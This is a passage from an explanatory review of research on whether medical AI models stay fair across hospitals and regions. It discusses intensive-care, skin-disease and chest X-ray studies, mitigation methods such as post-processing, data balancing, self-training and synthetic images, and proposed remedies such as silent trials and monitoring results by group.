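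The results also depend on the assumed graph. If the developer leaves out a variable that differs between the settings and affects the outcome, its influence will appear in the test as a direct effect of the setting. In intensive care, the obvious candidate is the reason for admission. Schrouff and colleagues describe it as a main driver of all the other variables, but their data did not include it. Records of previous illnesses were also missing for many patients. In dermatology, the Australian and New Zealand data had no medical histories, so the researchers could match patients only on age and sex. Biopsies had confirmed some of the diagnoses in those data, which may account for part of the label shift.

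Other researchers can repeat the intensive-care study, since anyone who signs a user agreement can get MIMIC-III. The dermatology data are private, so nobody outside the project can check the larger of the two results.

### Whether unequal accuracy means unfairness

Three years later, five of the seventeen authors took part in a study of how much an accuracy gap can reveal about fairness, presented in the main track of NeurIPS 2025. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness, even with unlimited data that represent the population well.

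Their reason is that some groups are harder to predict than others. Suppose that every intensive-care patient has either a 10% or a 40% risk of a long stay, and that a model calculates each patient's risk exactly. Its most accurate prediction is always a short stay, which is right for 90% of the low-risk patients and 60% of the high-risk ones. If 80% of younger patients and 20% of older patients are low-risk, the model's accuracy is 84% for younger patients and 66% for older ones. No model with the same information could be more accurate for either group. To close the 18-point gap, a developer would have to make the model's predictions for younger patients less accurate.

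Pfohl and colleagues examined six simple causal graphs of how groups can differ and found none in which the best possible model is guaranteed to perform equally well across groups. They propose a "controlled evaluation" alongside the usual comparison. This means reweighting the whole population so that a chosen variable has the same distribution as in the group of interest, then comparing the resulting accuracy with the group's actual accuracy. In the example, reweighting all patients to match the older group's mix of risks gives 66% accuracy, the same as the older patients' actual figure, so the difference in risk explains the whole gap.

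The right variable to control for depends on the causal graph. Controlling for the model's inputs is enough if the groups differ only in how common each input is. Controlling for the outcome is enough if they differ only in how common the outcome is, but only when the model does not use a patient's group as an input. Controlling for the predicted risk works in all six graphs if the model is the best possible one for every group.

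Pfohl and colleagues compared model performance across racial and ethnic groups in US census data. Differences in the inputs explained much of the performance gap in predicting who earned over $50,000, but generally not in predicting who had public health insurance. People with the same recorded characteristics but from different groups had different chances of having public insurance, and adding group as an input improved the insurance predictions for nearly all groups.

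Controlling for the inputs can also hide a model's flaws. If a model fits one kind of patient poorly, and that kind is more common in one group, controlling for the inputs will make the gap disappear even though a better model could have reduced it. If the data are a biased sample of the patients the model is meant for, both the ordinary and the controlled comparisons can be misleading unless the evaluator knows how the bias arose.

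By this argument, the 1-point gap in the American data does not prove that the skin model was fair there, and some of the 21-point gap in Australia and New Zealand may exist because older patients at cancer clinics are harder to diagnose from photographs, rather than because the model is unfair. Comparing accuracy within single conditions does not settle the matter, because the model is given each patient's age. A good model would rank a growth typical of old age higher for an older patient, and so would identify it more often in older patients than in younger ones. That could explain the pattern in seborrheic keratosis in Australia, but not why it is absent from the source data, where the model also had the patients' ages.

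Difficulty probably does not explain the whole gap. The model was trained on American teledermatology cases, so it was almost certainly not the best possible model for an Australian cancer clinic. Schrouff and colleagues' accuracy figures do not show how much of the gap a better model could remove.

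## Experiment: trials of mitigation methods, and the remedies proposed

Schrouff and colleagues tried to correct the fairness gap in the intensive-care model before moving it. For the skin model, they tried adding training data from a second region. Neither method made its model measurably fairer in the new setting.

### Correcting the intensive-care model for age

Schrouff and colleagues corrected the intensive-care model on data from the general units and then applied it to the cardiac units. They used post-processing, which adjusts a trained model's predictions without changing the model itself. The method came from a 2021 paper by Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin, one of Schrouff's co-authors, and Mario Lučić. One version aimed at demographic parity across age groups, and another at equalized odds.

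| Version and measure | General units, corrected | Cardiac units, uncorrected | Cardiac units, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity version: demographic parity gap | 0.00001 | 0.066 | 0.078 |
| Equalized odds version: equalized odds gap | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Equalized odds version: accuracy gap (points) | 0.8 | 7.0 | 11.4 |

In the general units, each version nearly eliminated the gap it was meant to reduce, and the equalized odds version also cut the accuracy gap from about 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the equalized odds version tripled the equalized odds gap and widened the accuracy gap compared with the uncorrected model. The demographic parity version made no clear difference there, since the change from 0.066 to 0.078 is smaller than the 0.025 margin of error.

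A correction that makes a model fair in one setting can make it unfair in another. Suppose that, among patients who will have long stays, the uncorrected model flags 80% of older and 60% of younger patients in the general units. Cancelling a quarter of the older patients' flags brings both figures to 60%. But if the uncorrected model flags 60% of both groups in the cardiac units, the same rule lowers the figure for older patients there to 45%, creating a gap of 15 points. Something like this may have happened with patients aged 45 to 64, for whom the model did relatively badly only in the general units.

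Schrouff and colleagues say that their analysis predicted the result. It predicted only that the correction would no longer be guaranteed to work, not that the gap would grow. They also tried just one post-processing method, on one move to a new setting.

The shift may not be the only cause of the deterioration. A gap of 0.00001 is far smaller than the differences expected by chance between age groups in a test set of about 1,760 patients, so Schrouff and colleagues probably measured it on the same patients they used to fit the correction. If so, some of the deterioration could be overfitting, which would also have appeared with new patients from the general units.

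### Adding skin data from another region

For the skin model, Schrouff and colleagues added the Australian and New Zealand cases to the American training data, which roughly doubled the training set and gave it many more cases of skin cancer. During training, they drew batches from the two datasets with equal probability. They then tested the model in Colombia.

Joint training made practically no difference to the age gap among Colombian adults. The gap in top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the model ranks the correct condition first, was 11.5 points for the model trained only on American data and 11.4 points after joint training. The 12.9-point gap given earlier is for top-3 accuracy, so comparing it with the new figure would wrongly suggest a small improvement.

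The shift tests help explain why. The American data differed from the Colombian data in the frequency of 3 conditions. The combined data differed in 5, including cancer-related conditions, which had not differed before. More varied training data are not necessarily more similar to the data from a new hospital. However, Schrouff and colleagues did not tune the proportions of the mixture, and a better mixture might have worked better.

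### A larger test on chest X-rays

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. The models predicted whether an X-ray showed an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or no abnormality.

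Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training with five alternatives. Two of these gave more weight to groups that were rare or badly served. Two others were adversarial methods, which train a model so that the patient's group is hard to predict from its internal representation. The fifth averaged the model's parameters over the course of training. The researchers measured fairness by the difference between groups in how often a model missed an illness.

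The mitigation methods worked in the setting where the models were trained. A model trained in the standard way missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some of the alternatives closed that gap with almost no loss of overall performance. But when recognising normal X-rays, the fairer models tended to give probabilities that were less equally reliable across groups. For example, a predicted probability of 30% might correspond to an actual rate of 30% in one group and 40% in another.

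Yang and colleagues then asked whether the models that were fairest in Boston were also fairest elsewhere. They correlated fairness in Boston with fairness elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and patient characteristic. In 5, the correlation was negative, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In 3 more, it was positive but below 0.5. For fluid around the lungs and age, it was 0.98. Overall performance was much more predictable, with a high correlation between Boston and elsewhere in every combination.

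Even a correlation of 0.98 does not mean that the gaps stayed the same size, because every model's gap could double without changing the ranking of the models. The results for race also rest on less evidence than the others, because only the Boston and Californian datasets recorded race.

A shift can create a gap between groups by harming one more than another. For example, Yang and colleagues trained a model in California to recognise normal X-rays and tested it in Boston. The rate at which it wrongly declared sick patients healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, so the gap between the sexes grew from close to zero to 3.2 points.

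A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing any data from the new setting. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing one, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and patient characteristic. On average, fairness gaps on the outside datasets were smaller when they picked the model whose internal representation contained the least information about the patient's group than when they picked the model with the smallest gap on the original data. Of the six training methods, an adversarial one did best.

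This is some of the best evidence that a method can help even without a guarantee. Yang and colleagues found that both the images and the frequency of disease differed between the datasets, so the assumptions behind most guarantees did not hold. But the improvement is an average over many settings, and the gap could still be larger at a particular hospital. The p-values, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, are a poor guide to the size of the improvement. They appear to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same results, and drawing more resamples would make them smaller.

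### When balancing the training data fails

Developers often try to make a model fairer by balancing its training data, so that the outcome is equally common in every group. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) examines when this works. Alexander D'Amour and Silvia Chiappa coauthored both this paper and the one on fairness in new medical settings.

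Balancing gives each combination of outcome Y and group Z the weight

P(Y) × P(Z) / P(Y, Z)

Their main real-world example was recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities. About half of the women in the data are blond but only 7% of the men, so a model can learn to use a person's sex as a clue to hair colour. With equal numbers of men and women, 28.5% of people would be blond. Each blond man would get a weight of 0.285 × 0.5 / 0.035 ≈ 4.1, and each blond woman about 0.57.

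Balancing raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 31% to 67%, still well below the overall accuracy of 84%. The researchers suspected that some other characteristic, related to both sex and hair colour but not balanced, was still skewing the model's predictions.

They also tried a training penalty that pushes a model towards equalized odds, this time on the unbalanced data. The equalized odds gap fell to 0.001, but accuracy was only 15% in the group where the model performed worst. The model was probably about equally bad at recognising blond hair in men and women. A hospital that monitored only this gap could mistake a similar failure for a success.

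None of these experiments used medical data, but they show why a developer should draw the causal graph before balancing a medical dataset. Age, for instance, may be related to both the disease and the type of clinic a patient visits, and balancing age against disease would leave the clinic's influence in place.

### Methods that improved fairness in the new setting

Some methods have done better, usually by using unlabelled data from the new setting. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2022) used self-training, in which a model learns partly from its own predictions. The model first learns from labelled source data, with a fairness constraint. It then labels images from the new setting, and the training keeps only the high-confidence labels. The model learns to give the same answer when an image is cropped, rotated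 or otherwise altered, and the cycle repeats. An and colleagues gave extra weight to groups with few high-confidence labels, because ordinary self-training tends to favour the groups a model already handles well.

They tested this on photographs of faces, with gender as the label to predict and race as the sensitive attribute. A model trained for fairness on one collection had an equalized odds gap of 2.4 points there and 9.8 points on a second collection. Ordinary self-training raised accuracy on the second collection from 74% to 84% but only reduced the gap from 9.8 to 9.3 points. With the extra weighting, accuracy was 86% and the gap was 5.7 points.

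The gap was still more than twice as large as on the source data. A simpler combination of a fairness method and an adversarial method reached a gap of 5.3, but its accuracy was only 75%. The main gain from An and colleagues' method was therefore that it improved fairness and accuracy together.

The method would be harder to use for skin disease, because the alterations must imitate the difference between the two settings without changing the correct answer. Changing the colours in a photograph may imitate a new camera, but it can also change how a rash looks. An and colleagues' theoretical guarantee also assumes that the model supplying the labels is wrong in fewer than a third of cases in every group, but Schrouff and colleagues' skin model ranked the correct condition first in 54% of American cases and 32% of Australian and New Zealand ones. The method also requires each target patient's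 sensitive attribute. Hospitals usually have patients' age and sex, but not always their race or skin type.

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, added synthetic images to the training data. They trained an image generator on real medical images, used it to generate new images of particular diseases, and trained the diagnostic model on both real and synthetic images. In some versions, they also specified a characteristic such as the patient's sex, and generated equal numbers of images of men and women with each condition.

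For chest X-rays, they trained on Californian data and tested on data from the US National Institutes of Health. Synthetic images improved average performance by 5.2% and reduced the performance gap between the sexes by 44.6%. Both figures are relative, so a little over half of the original gap remained. This result is the more impressive one because the generator had learned only from the Californian X-rays, so the developer needed no data from the new hospital.

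Ktena and colleagues used skin images from the United States, Australia and Colombia, as the fairness paper did, with 27 categories of condition. In one test, they limited the under-represented sex to at most 100 training images. Adding synthetic images raised the model's sensitivity to three skin cancers in the Australian data by 63.5% relative to the baseline, and narrowed the gap between the sexes. Standard image alterations, such as random changes of colour and angle, sometimes made the model less fair.

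These are the most encouraging results for the problem Schrouff and colleagues described, but they do not show that synthetic images would have closed the 21-point age gap in Australia and New Zealand. The test measured the gap between the sexes, which was only about 2 points in the original model. The skin-image generator was also trained on unlabelled Australian and Colombian images. A developer repeating this would need photographs from the new clinic before training the model, but the photographs would not need diagnoses.

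Foundation models, which learn from very large datasets before developers adapt them to particular tasks, might also help. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* cites work by Guo and colleagues in which foundation models trained on health records withstood changes over time better than traditional models. It also cites Cabanillas Silva and colleagues, who found that models' performance drifted markedly between medical institutions. Both findings concern overall performance, not fairness between groups.

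### The five remedies

Schrouff and colleagues proposed remedies for five stages of a model's development, adapting a 2021 review of ethics in medical machine learning by Irene Chen and colleagues. They did not test the remedies, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The earliest choice is which problem to work on, and Schrouff and colleagues suggest tasks where an unfair model would do less harm or where clinical practice or policy already provides safeguards. For example, a model that helps schedule beds is a safer candidate than one that decides who sees a specialist. Choosing a safer task does not make the model fairer, but it limits the harm if its fairness does not carry over to a new setting.

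Schrouff and colleagues also recommend collecting data early from the places where the model will be used. The experiments support this fairly well. An and colleagues needed only unlabelled data from the target setting, as did Ktena and colleagues for skin disease. The joint training trial suggests that data from another new place are a poor substitute. However, Schrouff and colleagues' shift tests need labels.

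A developer can also choose a different outcome to predict. Schrouff and colleagues give the example of image segmentation, in which a model outlines a structure in an image instead of diagnosing a disease. A doctor can see and correct a badly drawn outline, while a wrong diagnosis may be harder to spot. But none of the trials compared how well fairness transfers in the two kinds of task, and a model that outlines tumours less accurately in older patients could still affect their treatment.

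Schrouff and colleagues advise using a mitigation algorithm only if the data satisfy its assumptions. They say their own tests should be used to reveal potential problems, not to certify what has stayed the same. They also suggest having experts design the model's inputs by hand. In 2019 Bret Nestor and colleagues found that this made models based on health records more robust to change, but they did not measure fairness.

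The last remedy applies once the model reaches a hospital. Schrouff and colleagues suggest starting with a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions for real patients but doctors do not act on them. The hospital can then retrain the model if necessary and monitor its fairness once it is in use. A silent trial would have exposed the corrected intensive-care model's failure before it affected anyone's care.

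Yang and colleagues' results strongly support this step. In their 2023 preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, they argued that a developer's assurance that a model is fair when tested does not guarantee that it will be fair in new settings, and that monitoring the model where it is used may be more valuable. In the published version, they noted that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to validate medical AI models on outside data. They called for continuous monitoring of results for each group as well as overall.

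Monitoring accuracy by group takes more patients than monitoring it overall. If a model is right about 80% of the time, a hospital needs roughly 150 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point gap, about the size of the one in Colombia. It needs about 2,800 in each to detect a 3-point gap. The hospital also needs to know the true outcomes. The length of an intensive-care stay is known within days, but a skin diagnosis may require a dermatologist or a biopsy, and doctors do not biopsy every patient.

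Pfohl and colleagues argued in 2025 that a gap between groups may only mean that one group's outcomes are harder to predict. Before adjusting the predictions, a hospital should check whether the gap remains among comparable patients, and then whether retraining on local data reduces it.
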